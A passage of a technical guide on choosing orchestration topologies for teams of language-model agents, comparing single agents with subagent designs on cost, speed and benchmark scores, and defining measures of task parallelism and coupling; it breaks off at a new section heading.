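# Choosing an orchestration topology for teams of language-model agents

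## The four topologies and the terms used to describe them

An orchestration topology is the arrangement that determines when each agent in a team of language-model agents runs and which agents pass information to which. Some early designs copied human offices. In MetaGPT, for example, agents act as product manager, architect and engineer, and hand each other requirement documents and system designs (Qi, Ma and colleagues, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, 2026). Researchers and companies have since tried many other arrangements, with very uneven results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared teams with a single agent and found results ranging from an 81% gain on financial analysis to a 70% loss on a planning game. Builders therefore have to fit the arrangement to the task, and the terminology for doing so is still unsettled.

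### Agents, context windows and subagents

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, and it retains nothing once it has answered. It handles text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's family of models. Everything the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself, must fit in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million characters. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect developers call context rot, so a large window alone isn't enough for long jobs.

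An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Most of these actions are tool calls, in which the model names a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and supplies the settings for it. The surrounding software then runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Kim and colleagues represent this as a growing history h, which starts with only the task. At each step the model picks an action α based on h, the environment returns an observation o, and the pair (α, o) goes onto the end of h. In their example, the agent searches for "pandas" and the tool reports five files. Both the search and its result stay in the history and can influence every later choice, until the history outgrows the context window and the software has to cut it.

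A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do a bounded job in its own context and report back. The documentation that Anthropic publishes for Claude Code, its coding agent, spells out what "its own context" means in practice. A new subagent receives instructions for its role and a task message that the main agent writes. It usually also receives the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not receive the conversation so far, or the files that the main agent has already read. When it finishes, only its report goes back. (There is one exception, the fork, which inherits the whole parent conversation.)

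Two agents can run on the same model and still work from different facts. They share the model's training, but whatever one reads or decides during the job stays in its own context until it reaches the other through a message, a report or a shared file. Messages are much shorter than the work behind them, so a team loses some of its overall context when it compresses that context into messages. Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax". A single agent, by contrast, can use its whole history at every step, as long as that history fits in the context window.

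### One dinner, arranged four ways

A large share of the designs in use follow one of four topologies: parallel, sequential, lead-agent or layered. *AdaptOrch* (Yu, 2026) defines all four, but calls the lead-agent topology "hierarchical" and the layered one "hybrid".

A small example shows how the four topologies differ. A host wants help with a dinner for eight on Saturday, with one vegetarian guest. There are four subtasks: choose the menu, write the shopping list, draw up a cooking timetable and write the invitation. The list and the timetable depend on the menu. The invitation depends only on the host's request. Suppose an agent needs four minutes for the menu and three for each of the other subtasks.

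In a parallel topology, all four agents start at once. Each has the host's request and its own instructions, and a merging step joins the four outputs at the end. The work takes four minutes plus the merge. The invitation will be fine, but the shopping list and timetable agents each have to guess the menu. The shopping list will probably be wrong, and the merged plan may describe three different dinners. The same arrangement would have worked well if the host had named the dishes in the request.

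A sequential topology runs the subtasks one after another, and each agent receives the output of earlier ones. The menu comes first, then the list, the timetable and the invitation, for a total of thirteen minutes. The parts can now fit together, but the invitation is delayed ten minutes by subtasks it doesn't depend on. Yu's procedure returns the last agent's output as the final result, so the host receives only the invitation unless that agent includes the earlier work in its answer.

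A lead-agent topology puts one agent in charge. In Yu's description, the lead divides the task, assigns the pieces, monitors progress and reconciles the reports, while each subagent carries out its assignment and reports back. Here the lead might start subagents on the menu and the invitation, notice that the vegetarian main course contains chicken stock, send the menu back, and only then start the list and the timetable. The lead sees every report, while each subagent sees its own assignment and whatever else the lead chooses to add.

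A lead stays in charge during the run and can change the plan after each report. This sets it apart from an agent that only divides the work, such as the one in *AdaptOrch* that splits every task into subtasks before the system picks a topology. But with a lead, everything passes through one context, which Kim and colleagues describe as a bottleneck.

A layered topology runs groups of parallel subtasks in successive stages. The menu and the invitation make up one stage, and the list and the timetable make up the next, which starts when the menu and the invitation are both finished, so the whole job takes seven minutes. Agents within a stage don't see each other's work, but in Yu's version each receives the outputs of all earlier stages. Waiting for a whole stage to finish can waste time. If the invitation took six minutes, the list and the timetable would start at minute six, even though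 the menu they need was ready at minute four.

### Run order and communication are separate questions

The word "topology" covers two decisions a builder has to make: the order in which the subtasks run and who communicates with whom. Some of the more formal papers treat these separately. *MOC* (2026) defines a communication topology as a directed graph, a diagram with a point for each agent and an arrow wherever information flows from one agent to another. The same graph can be written as a grid of ones and zeros, with a one in row i and column j if agent i passes information to agent j. The grid doesn't show when each agent runs, and the paper defines the order of execution separately. *TopoDIM* (2026) likewise uses a separate scheduling function to produce a running order for the agents from the graph.

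For the dinner, the graph has arrows from the menu to the list and from the menu to the timetable, so the menu must be written before either of them. The graph doesn't determine whether the list and the timetable are written at the same time or one after the other, or when the invitation is written. The dependencies and the running order therefore limit each other, but neither fully determines the other.

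This matters most for lead agents. Anthropic documents that Claude Code can start several subagents at once on independent investigations, or chain them. In the chain, each subagent returns its result to the lead, which passes the relevant parts to the next one. The subagents run in sequence but don't communicate directly. The lead's filtering may spare the next agent some clutter or drop a detail it needed, whereas in a plain chain each agent's output goes straight to the next. The four designs can therefore be combined, since a lead can run its subagents in parallel, in sequence or in stages.

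Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an arrangement that doesn't fit any of the four names. A lead session puts tasks on a shared list, and teammates with separate contexts claim the tasks and message each other directly. No teammate can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. In the dinner example, teammates could claim the list and the timetable as soon as the menu was done, even if the invitation wasn't. Tasks run in dependency order, as in a layered topology, but teammates don't have to wait for a whole stage to finish. Communication combines a lead with direct messages between equals.

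Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing what agents do. In a team with a lead, the lead coordinates by dividing the task and watching progress, while communication carries the findings. When agents debate as equals, the same messages carry findings and direct the work.

### The same names for different designs

Yu sorts teams mainly by the order in which their agents run, while Kim and colleagues sort them by which agents communicate with each other. The two sets of names overlap, so they are easy to confuse.

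| Arrangement | Name in Yu | Name in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work at the same time without contact; a final step joins their outputs | Parallel | Independent |
| Subtasks run one after another, each with earlier outputs | Sequential | None |
| A lead agent divides the work and reconciles the reports | Hierarchical | Centralized |
| Groups of parallel subtasks run in successive stages | Hybrid | None |
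| Agents debate with each other in rounds, without a lead | None | Decentralized |
| A lead agent directs the work, and subagents also exchange some messages | None | Hybrid |

The term "hybrid" has two meanings. Yu uses it for layered stages, in which the system divides the dependency graph into parallel groups and runs the groups in order. Kim and colleagues use it for a lead agent plus a limited number of messages between subagents. A layered team needs neither a lead nor messages between subagents, and a team with both may have no stages, so a score for one kind of hybrid is not evidence about the other.

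Two cells in the right-hand column are empty because Kim and colleagues tested neither a sequential chain nor stages that follow from a dependency graph. Their centralized teams come closest to stages, since they work in rounds and later work can build on earlier reports. But the rounds come from how the lead works and don't reflect which subtasks depend on which. The study's measurements apply directly to parallel and lead-agent teams, and using them to recommend a chain or a layered design is extrapolation.

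Even "parallel" and "independent" match only loosely. In Yu's parallel topology, agents work on different subtasks, and another agent then merges their results, or settles the conflicts if the outputs disagree too much. Kim and colleagues' independent teams concatenate their outputs without comparing them, a deliberate choice to isolate what parallel work contributes without any checking. Their independent team is therefore a parallel topology with about the weakest merge possible, and a builder who adds a competent merging step should expect somewhat different results.

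Other papers use the terms differently. The "centralized" team in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) consists of three specialists who work in parallel and a summarizer who compares their outputs and resolves conflicts. Since no agent divides the work or directs the specialists, this is a parallel topology with a strong merge. *Qualixar OS* (2026), which presents software for running agent teams, lists twelve topologies and files the layered one under "DAG" (directed acyclic graph), a diagram whose arrows never form a loop. Qi and colleagues use "hybrid" in yet another sense, to mean central strategy with decentralized execution, and they place all of *AdaptOrch* under that heading because a central orchestrator selects the topology. Because usage varies this much, it is safer to identify a design by when each agent starts and what it receives than by its label.

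### Products that let agents start subagents

Subagents are now common in commercial tools. When OpenAI released subagents for general use in its coding agent Codex on 16 March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that many coding agents already supported them.

According to documentation from September 2026, OpenAI offers subagents in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Both products start subagents in parallel and combine their results into one response. At most ChatGPT Work settings, the user has to ask for subagents, but at the Ultra setting, ChatGPT can delegate unprompted when parallel agents would make the work much faster or better. Codex delegates when the user asks or when a project's instruction files call for it.

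Claude Code automatically delegates a task when it matches the description of an available subagent. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, up to 20 subagents can run at once by default, and subagents can start their own subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation. Agent teams, whose members can message each other directly, were still experimental in October, and users had to turn them on.

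Some systems go far beyond these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of work up to May 2026, reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained it to act as a lead that can start up to 100 subagents. The reported figure for its successor, K2.6, is 300. K2.5 learned in training how many subagents to start, so the lead determines the size of the team and the builder no longer sets it in advance.

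## Deciding whether one agent is enough

In Codex and Claude Code, a user can turn on subagents with one sentence in a prompt, and pays for them whether or not they improve the result. According to Anthropic's documentation, subagent requests in Claude Code count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. The first arrangement to try is therefore a single agent that does the whole task with the same tools a team would have. Its score is the single-agent baseline, which a team has to beat.

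A team of agents can outperform a single agent for several reasons. It may use more compute, since several agents produce more tokens than one. Its subagents start with empty contexts, without the clutter that the main agent has built up. They can do some of the work in parallel, so the user waits less. A second agent may also check something that the first assumed. Only the shorter wait requires several agents. A single agent can be given more compute, a fresh session or an instruction to check its work, and a builder who gives it none of these can't tell what caused the team's gain.

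Final scores also don't show how long each setup took or how much it spent. The score after twenty minutes matters to someone waiting for the result, while a company that runs the same job ten thousand times cares more about the score after three dollars of spending per run. A team can score higher than one agent at equal time but lower at equal cost, because it spends money faster.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens are used to copy context into each agent, send messages between agents and summarize work at each handoff. This added computation can cancel out the time saved by working in parallel, and Anthropic warns that teams often take longer overall than a single agent. It recommends parallel agents for thoroughness rather than speed. These figures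 come from Anthropic's own testing, and the article doesn't describe the tasks tested.

### One agent and five team designs at equal thinking tokens

If a team's advantage is only extra compute, it should disappear once both sides get the same amount. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this, and also gave a theoretical reason to expect it. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. If the team computes M from C, then M can't hold more information about Y than C does:

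I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The lowest error rate achievable from C is never higher than the lowest achievable from M, because a single agent with C could write M for itself and apply whatever rule the team's last agent uses to turn M into an answer. It would then make exactly the same mistakes, and it may also have a better rule available.

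This argument holds only if the single agent makes full use of its context, which real models don't, and if everything in the messages comes from that context. If a subagent opens a web page the single agent would never have reached, it brings in information from outside that context, and the inequality no longer applies. The argument is therefore much stronger for reasoning over a fixed context than for search.

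Tran and Kiela tested closed reasoning by giving four models questions that require combining several facts, with no tools. They compared a single agent with five team designs, including a sequential chain, parallel subtasks and a debate. All had the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. With a cap of 1,000, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct and the best team, the debate, averaged 38.8%. With a cap of 10,000, the gap nearly closed, as the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best team 42.3%.

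The study capped thinking tokens, which don't include prompts, so the context copied to each agent didn't count toward a team's cap. Agents also didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at a cap of 1,000 tokens, the sequential team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent but did worse. Of 1,175 questions, 124 were answered correctly only by the single agent and 72 only by the team.

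Teams beat single agents in some tests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder of the two benchmarks, the debate scored 3 to 5 points higher than the plain single agent at every cap from 500 tokens up. Telling the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering cut that lead to 3 points or less, and removed it at one cap. Tran and Kiela also tested a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on deliberately damaged context. The sequential team did better than the single agent when they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the single agent did better at 30%. The team never led when they added irrelevant sentences. A long or somewhat cluttered context is therefore a weaker reason to split reasoning among agents than it seems.

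### Ordinary coding runs

Building software takes tools, files and hours of work, so results on closed questions may not apply to it. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, ten at each of three difficulty levels. In NL2Repo, the agent writes a Python library to meet a written specification. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds an existing program and can run a working copy, the reference program, on any input. Both benchmarks score the finished code by the share of hidden tests it passes.

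One agent either worked alone in Codex or could choose to delegate independent parts of the task to subagents, up to 20 at once. Each run ended when the agent declared the job done or after four hours. The table gives averages per task, with subagents running on the same model as the main agent. The last column is the extra cost divided by the points gained.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents | Multiple | Extra cost per point |
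|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 | 3.8 | $2.90 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 | 3.2 | $10.50 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 | 3.1 | $2.50 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 | 2.6 | $1.90 |

Lyu and colleagues priced all three generations at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so the dollar figures really compare token use.

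On ProgramBench, each point gained by using a team cost more than five times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-6.1 Sol. But 2.5 points of GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.7-point gain came from one task, hush, where the single agent scored 13.0 and the team 87.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.1 on hush by itself, so the 13.0 looks more like one bad run than a lasting weakness. The remaining 2.2 points cost $4 each. The team was also unlucky on quinn, a networking library, where it scored 28 points below the single agent, partly because a subagent's module made every client call wait 30 seconds.

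Differences of this size are common between identical runs. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by 7.1 points on average, and when Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison, the team's advantage changed sign on 10 of the 30 tasks. Averaging over 30 tasks reduces this noise, but the 1.2-point gain is still smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.6 points if the differences follow a bell curve (a mean absolute difference of 7.1 points implies a standard deviation of about 8.9, and 8.9/√30 ≈ 1.6).

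The result for GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench is somewhat more reliable because it comes from two runs per setup. The team scored 2.2 points higher than the single agent at 2.6 times the cost, doing better on 22 tasks and worse on 8. Since the later models also gained, it seems likely that teams have a small real advantage on ProgramBench. On NL2Repo, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −3.3 to +8.4 points, so the gain could well be zero.

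At equal cost, the team has no lead on either benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, three dollars took the single agent to 67.6% and the team to zero, because the team had no working build yet. The single agent stayed level or ahead up to about $23, roughly four times the average cost of its own runs. It had usually stopped long before that point, though, so the comparison doesn't reveal what it would have done with the rest of the money. (The extended runs, in which neither setup could stop early, belong with the lead-agent topology.)

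Whether a team outperforms a single agent in the same amount of time depends on the benchmark. On NL2Repo, the team had passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes, against 16.9% for the single agent, and it finished in 19 minutes instead of 27. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules that subagents write in parallel can pass early. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The team's main agent got to that file later than the single agent did, and after 20 minutes the two were level. A user in a hurry might reasonably pay for subagents on a job whose modules are tested separately.

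Teams whose subagents ran on the smaller, cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 2 points below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

### How much of the gain is extra checking

Using subagents raised scores more on the hard ProgramBench tasks. For the three model generations, the median gains were 2.0, 5.6 and 8.4 points respectively on the ten hard tasks, compared with 1.7, 0.6 and 1.0 on the rest. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the main agent wrote almost all the code. In one set of 30 runs, only two of the 331 subagents wrote any of the product. The subagents mostly ran the reference program and reported what it did.

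One agent might be able to do that testing alone. Lyu and colleagues tried this on 16 hard tasks, including the ten from the random set. They first read 17 single-agent runs and found that every one stopped right after a check passed, while many hidden tests still failed. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's own tests had never connected to a database. The researchers then added a "probe sentence" to the prompt, instructing the agent to run the reference program across its whole public interface before writing anything, record the outputs, and check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

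| Model | One agent | Gain from subagents, mean (median) | Extra cost | Gain from probe sentence, mean (median) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 (+4.9) | +275% | +6.7 (+1.3) | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 (+6.7) | +291% | +0.8 (+2.5) | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 (+3.1) | +176% | −1.5 (−0.8) | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence recovered three quarters of the average gain for less than a fifth of the extra cost. On atlas, another database tool, the sentence raised the single agent's score from 47% to 75%, and subagents raised it to 77%. But half the tasks gained 1.3 points or less from the sentence, and the average depends heavily on five tasks that gained 12 to 28 points.

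The sentence had little effect on the later models. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for 67 minutes before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the average gain from subagents fell from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points over the three generations. Lyu and colleagues link the longer runs to the smaller gains, arguing that newer single agents check more of their own work and so leave less for subagents to add.

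The task-by-task scores make this trend look less certain. Without quinn, the last average would be 4.9 instead of 2.8. Most of the fall comes from the six tasks outside the random set, where the average gain dropped from 15 points to 3. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 80% and 93% alone on five of those six, which left little room for improvement. On the ten hard tasks from the random set, again without quinn, the average gain rose from 3.6 to 6.3 points. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 61% and 78% alone on seven tasks. Subagents added 8 to 10 points on six of them and about 3 on the other, lazygit. These are mostly single runs, but they suggest that as models improve, subagents become redundant on tasks the models can nearly finish alone but still help on harder ones.

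The probe sentence also requires a reference program to probe, which most software projects don't have. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to check every example in the specification instead. Its score fell on all four. Using subagents raised the score by 6 to 10 points on three of the tasks and lowered it by about 9 on the fourth. The probe sentence also didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol when that model ran in a different agent program, DeepSeek's dsh. Checking helps when the agent has a reliable source of feedback, which an instruction to check more can't provide.

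### Where subagents earned their cost

The strongest results for subagents come from a smaller replication with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, on ten random tasks from each benchmark with one run per setup. On ProgramBench, the average rose from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost, or about $11 per point. Nearly all of the gain came from three hard tasks (delta, solar and lightningcss), where subagents added 13 to 19 points each, well beyond the usual difference between reruns. The single agent had scored 63% to 77% on these tasks, far above the 45% baseline at which Kim and colleagues expect teams to stop being worthwhile.

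Opus 5.5 was also fairly good at deciding when to delegate. On six of the other ProgramBench tasks, it started at most two subagents, and the team and single-agent scores were within 2 points of each other. On NL2Repo, the team scored 90.5% and the single agent 94.4%, but only because the team left out helper code that the tests for one task needed. Scores on the other nine tasks were about even. Part of the gain on hard tasks may again be possible without a team, since a single Opus 5.5 agent stopped at 81.7% on atlas but reached 91.5% with the probe sentence.

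Not all evidence supports the advice to save subagents for hard tasks. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that Samway and colleagues, who ran a team of their own design on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, found the largest gains on the easy ones. The two groups agree that a prompt alone lets one agent recover part of the team's gain.

An engineer at Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that better prompts and better surrounding software had raised Claude's performance on web design and long coding jobs well above the baseline, until both methods stopped producing gains. He then turned to a multi-agent design, which was reasonable because he had already tried the simpler methods.

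### Anthropic's conditions for using several agents

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* names three situations in which several agents consistently do better than one. The first is when irrelevant material crowds the context. A support agent that looks up a customer's order might take in more than 2,000 tokens of order history, while a subagent could do the lookup and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The second is when the work splits into independent parts, such as research on separate markets. The third is when the work calls for specialization, for example because one agent has more than about 20 tools and keeps choosing the wrong one, or because its instructions conflict.

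For coding, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives rougher signals. It treats ten or more files to explore, or three or more independent pieces of work, as a strong sign in favour of subagents. It recommends using a single session for small tasks, edits to the same file and steps that each need the full output of the last. The guide is not entirely consistent, since it also recommends a chain of subagents for design, implementation and testing, which *Building multi-agent systems* lists among the bad places to divide work. The two guides probably disagree about how much context each phase needs from the last. The chain may work if a short written specification is enough for the next agent.

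Anthropic's position became firmer in October 2026. *Building agents* (2026) advises business customers to fold many of their subagents back into the main agent, particularly those that route requests, make plans or cover one subject area. A typical system has separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns, each from a different department, so it copies the customer's organization chart. One customer's public-facing agent had about a dozen specialist subagents, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

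Folding works by loading knowledge only when the agent needs it. Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025) describes a skill as a folder of instructions and scripts with a label of about 100 tokens. The agent always sees the labels and opens the full instructions, usually under 5,000 tokens, when a task calls for them. The shipping subagent becomes a shipping skill, and the agent that uses it still has the whole conversation in its context. Tool search loads tools in the same way, and Anthropic says it can cut token use by up to 85%. This weakens the case for specialization, because a long tool list no longer has to stay in the context.

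Anthropic reports that in its comparisons across several companies, single agents with skills frequently beat subagent designs on quality, often with lower costs and shorter waits. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, adds that one customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier team, but notes that the customers are anonymous. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the companies that came to Anthropic for help may have had unusually complicated systems, and a rebuilt system often improves for reasons unrelated to the number of agents. The findings do agree with the coding results and with Willison (2026), who sees the main value of subagents in keeping the main agent's context clear. He thinks the main agent can debug and review its own work perfectly well if it has tokens to spare.

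The October article still recommends subagents in three cases: a measurable loss of quality from an overloaded context, parallel tasks whose contexts nobody needs afterwards, and trouble with tool choice or conflicting instructions. The loss needs to be measurable because a limit found with one model may not exist in the next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks early as it neared its context limit. Engineers added context resets to compensate, then had to reconsider them when Opus 4.5 arrived.

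### A test before dividing anything

A builder can assign small jobs and chains of closely dependent edits to one agent without first testing whether one is enough. For other work, a builder can find out with a few dozen runs.

1. Choose at least ten real tasks with a trustworthy way of scoring them, and run one agent on each twice. Record the score, the cost and the time. The difference between the two runs indicates how large a gain has to be before it means anything. With differences as large as those on ProgramBench, ten tasks run once per setup leave a standard error of nearly 3 points.
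2. Read how the weakest runs ended. If the agent stopped because its own checks passed, give it something better to check against. If irrelevant material had filled its context, move instructions into skills, or restart it in a fresh session. Then run the tasks again.
3. If the scores are still too low, or the wait too long, let the same agent delegate and change nothing else.
4. Divide the extra cost by the points gained, and compare the scores at equal time and at equal cost. Keep the subagents if the points or the minutes saved are worth that price, and repeat the test when the model changes.

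## Measuring parallelism and coupling in a task

A builder whose single agent is too slow or not good enough next needs to know how the task can be divided into subtasks. A team can save time only on subtasks that can run at the same time, so the first thing to measure is parallelism. The second is coupling, which is how much the subtasks need to know about each other's decisions. The higher the coupling, the more can go wrong when separate agents do the work. Yu's *AdaptOrch* defines measures of both, starting from a dependency graph, a diagram of subtasks with an arrow wherever one must finish before another can start. Calculating the measures by hand takes a few minutes, but drawing the right graph is harder.

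### Work, critical path and width

Suppose a company wants a written recommendation on which of three suppliers to use. Someone has to set the criteria, research each supplier, compare the three and write the recommendation. Supplier C has a longer record to check than the other two.

| Subtask | Minutes | Waits for | Coupling, per arrow | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | 10 | Nothing | | 10 |
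| Research supplier A | 20 | Criteria | 0.3 | 30 |
| Research supplier B | 20 | Criteria | 0.3 | 30 |
| Research supplier C | 40 | Criteria | 0.3 | 50 |
| Compare | 10 | All three research subtasks | 0.7 | 60 |
| Write | 10 | Comparison | 1.0 | 70 |

The total work W is the sum of the durations w(v) of all subtasks v:

W = Σ w(v) = 110 minutes

The critical path is the chain of dependent subtasks that takes longest. Its length δ is the largest total over all paths P through the graph:

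δ = max over P of Σ w(v), for v in P

You can find it by hand by adding each subtask's duration to the latest finishing time among the subtasks it waits for. The last subtask finishes at 70 minutes, and the path that determines this time runs through the criteria, supplier C, the comparison and the writing. The subtasks for suppliers A and B could each take 20 minutes longer without delaying the recommendation, so a faster agent on either wouldn't bring it forward.

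The parallelism width ω is the size of the largest set of subtasks in which none depends on another, either directly or through other subtasks. Here it is 3, for the three suppliers. Finding the exact width takes more computing on a large graph, so for everyday use Yu suggests sorting the subtasks into stages and taking the size of the largest stage. This can undercount the width. In the dinner example, each of the two stages holds two subtasks, which gives 2, but the true width is 3 because the invitation, the list and the timetable don't depend on each other.

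However many agents the company uses, the job can't finish before the critical path does. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore

W/δ = 110/70 = 1.57

This leaves out the time it takes to start agents, brief them and merge their results. A team can save at most 40 minutes here, and any overhead on the critical path reduces that saving. With s agents, the job takes at least W/s minutes or δ minutes, whichever is longer. Two agents are enough to reach the limit here, because one can research supplier C while the other does A and then B. A third agent would save no more time, even though the width suggests using three.

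Yu weights subtasks by estimated tokens. If the aim is to finish sooner, minutes are the better unit, since an agent can spend twenty minutes waiting for a test suite and generate almost no tokens.

### Why the speed-up stays below the width

It's tempting to read a width of 3 as a threefold speed-up. A theorem that the mathematician Robert Dilworth published in 1950 shows why 3 is only an upper limit. In a chain, every subtask depends on the one before it, directly or indirectly. According to the theorem, the width equals the smallest number of chains that together cover all the subtasks. Three chains cover the supplier task: the critical path, supplier A alone and supplier B alone. No chain can hold more work than the critical path, so ω chains hold at most ω × δ minutes:

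W ≤ ω × δ, and therefore W/δ ≤ ω

The speed-up equals the width only if every chain in the cover is as long as the critical path, as with three independent subtasks of the same length. In the supplier task the chains take 70, 20 and 20 minutes, and the speed-up is about half the width. If all six subtasks took ten minutes each, the speed-up would still be only 1.5, because the work would be 60 minutes and the critical path 40.

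Yu's proof reverses this inequality. It cites Dilworth for the claim that the speed-up is at least the width when subtasks are equal, but the six ten-minute subtasks are a counterexample. The mistake weakens Yu's argument that topology matters more than the choice of model, but it doesn't affect the definitions of the measures.

A cruder limit, Amdahl's law, needs no graph. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest can't, then s workers give a speed-up of at most

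S(s) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the suppliers, 80 of the 110 minutes can run in parallel, so p is 0.73 and the formula gives a speedup of 1.94 with three agents. The highest speedup possible with this task graph is only 1.57, because supplier C is a single 40-minute subtask, while the formula divides the 80 minutes evenly, at about 27 minutes per agent.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues tested the law on teams of up to five agents in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). Each of their coding tasks had twenty subtasks with known dependencies. They set p at 0.9 for the highly parallel version, in which eighteen subtasks were independent; at 0.5 for the mixed version, in which ten were independent and ten formed a chain; and at 0.2 for the highly serial version, in which sixteen were interdependent. They assigned the subtasks to agents in advance.

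The speed-ups followed the predicted order. Even the highly parallel tasks, with a speed-up of 2.19, fell significantly short of what the formula predicted, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant shortfall. On the serial tasks, teams used on average 5.8 times the tokens of one agent for a speed-up of 1.13. When agents had to divide the subtasks among themselves, the median speed-up over all runs dropped from 1.36 to 0.88, which is slower than one agent, so a good task graph doesn't guarantee that a team will be fast.

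The formula can also underestimate the speedup, as it does for the mixed version. Amdahl's law describes work in which everyone waits while the serial part runs. But one agent could work through the chain of ten while a second did the ten independent subtasks. If all the subtasks took equally long, the two would finish in half the time one agent would need. The graph therefore gives a limit of 2 for two agents, while the formula gives 1.33. The formula is still useful for a rough guess before anyone has drawn a graph. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) uses it only that loosely, treating it as an analogy and citing experiments in which going from two to eight agents brought smaller and smaller savings.

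### Putting a number on coupling

Yu gives each arrow from a subtask u to a subtask v a coupling strength c(u,v) with one of four values:

| Value | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The outputs are fully independent |
| 0.3 | Weak | Shared context helps but isn't required |
| 0.7 | Strong | The output of one subtask is direct input to the other |
| 1.0 | Critical | The two have to be coherent in meaning |

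The mean coupling γ is the sum of these values divided by the number of arrows |E|:

γ = Σ c(u,v) / |E|

An agent could collect most of the facts about a supplier without seeing the criteria, so those three arrows get 0.3 each. The comparison takes the three reports as its input, so those arrows get 0.7 each. An agent writing the recommendation has to argue for what the comparison found, with the same reasons and reservations, so the last arrow gets 1.0. The seven values sum to 4.0, so the mean coupling is 0.57.

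Another builder might reasonably label the first three arrows 0.7, since the list of criteria is an output that goes straight to the researchers. The mean then becomes 5.2/7, or 0.74. Yu's routing rule treats anything above 0.6 as high, so one debatable label can change the topology it recommends.

The mean can also mislead. Adding two more suppliers would lower it to 0.55, even though the comparison would be harder. A graph with nine weak arrows and one critical arrow has a mean of only 0.37, which obscures the link that separate agents are most likely to get wrong. The largest value is easy to record next to the mean.

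Organization theorists faced a similar problem decades ago. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, objected that their field's standard scale only ranked kinds of dependence and didn't measure amounts. They repeated two earlier researchers' question of whether three links of the weakest kind amount to more or less dependence than one of the strongest. Under Yu's values, three weak links add up to 0.9, slightly less than the 1.0 for one critical link, but he has no measurements to support the spacing between his values.

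In *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, a review of research on how organizations divide work, Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) recommend calling two tasks interdependent if the value of doing each one changes depending on whether the other is done. A builder can test a version of this by running the supplier research with and without the criteria and scoring both sets of reports. The test needs repeats, as the single-agent baseline did, so it is probably worth the expense only for a link that decides the topology.

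That definition comes from *Organization design* (Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen, 2012), which distinguishes interdependence between tasks from interdependence between the agents who do them. The arrow from comparison to writing has the highest coupling in the example, but that coupling requires no messages if one agent does both tasks. Puranam and colleagues also argue that interdependent agents don't need to exchange information if each can predict what the other will do. For example, if all three researchers know to record prices in euros before tax, they don't have to ask each other.

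### Coupling without an arrow

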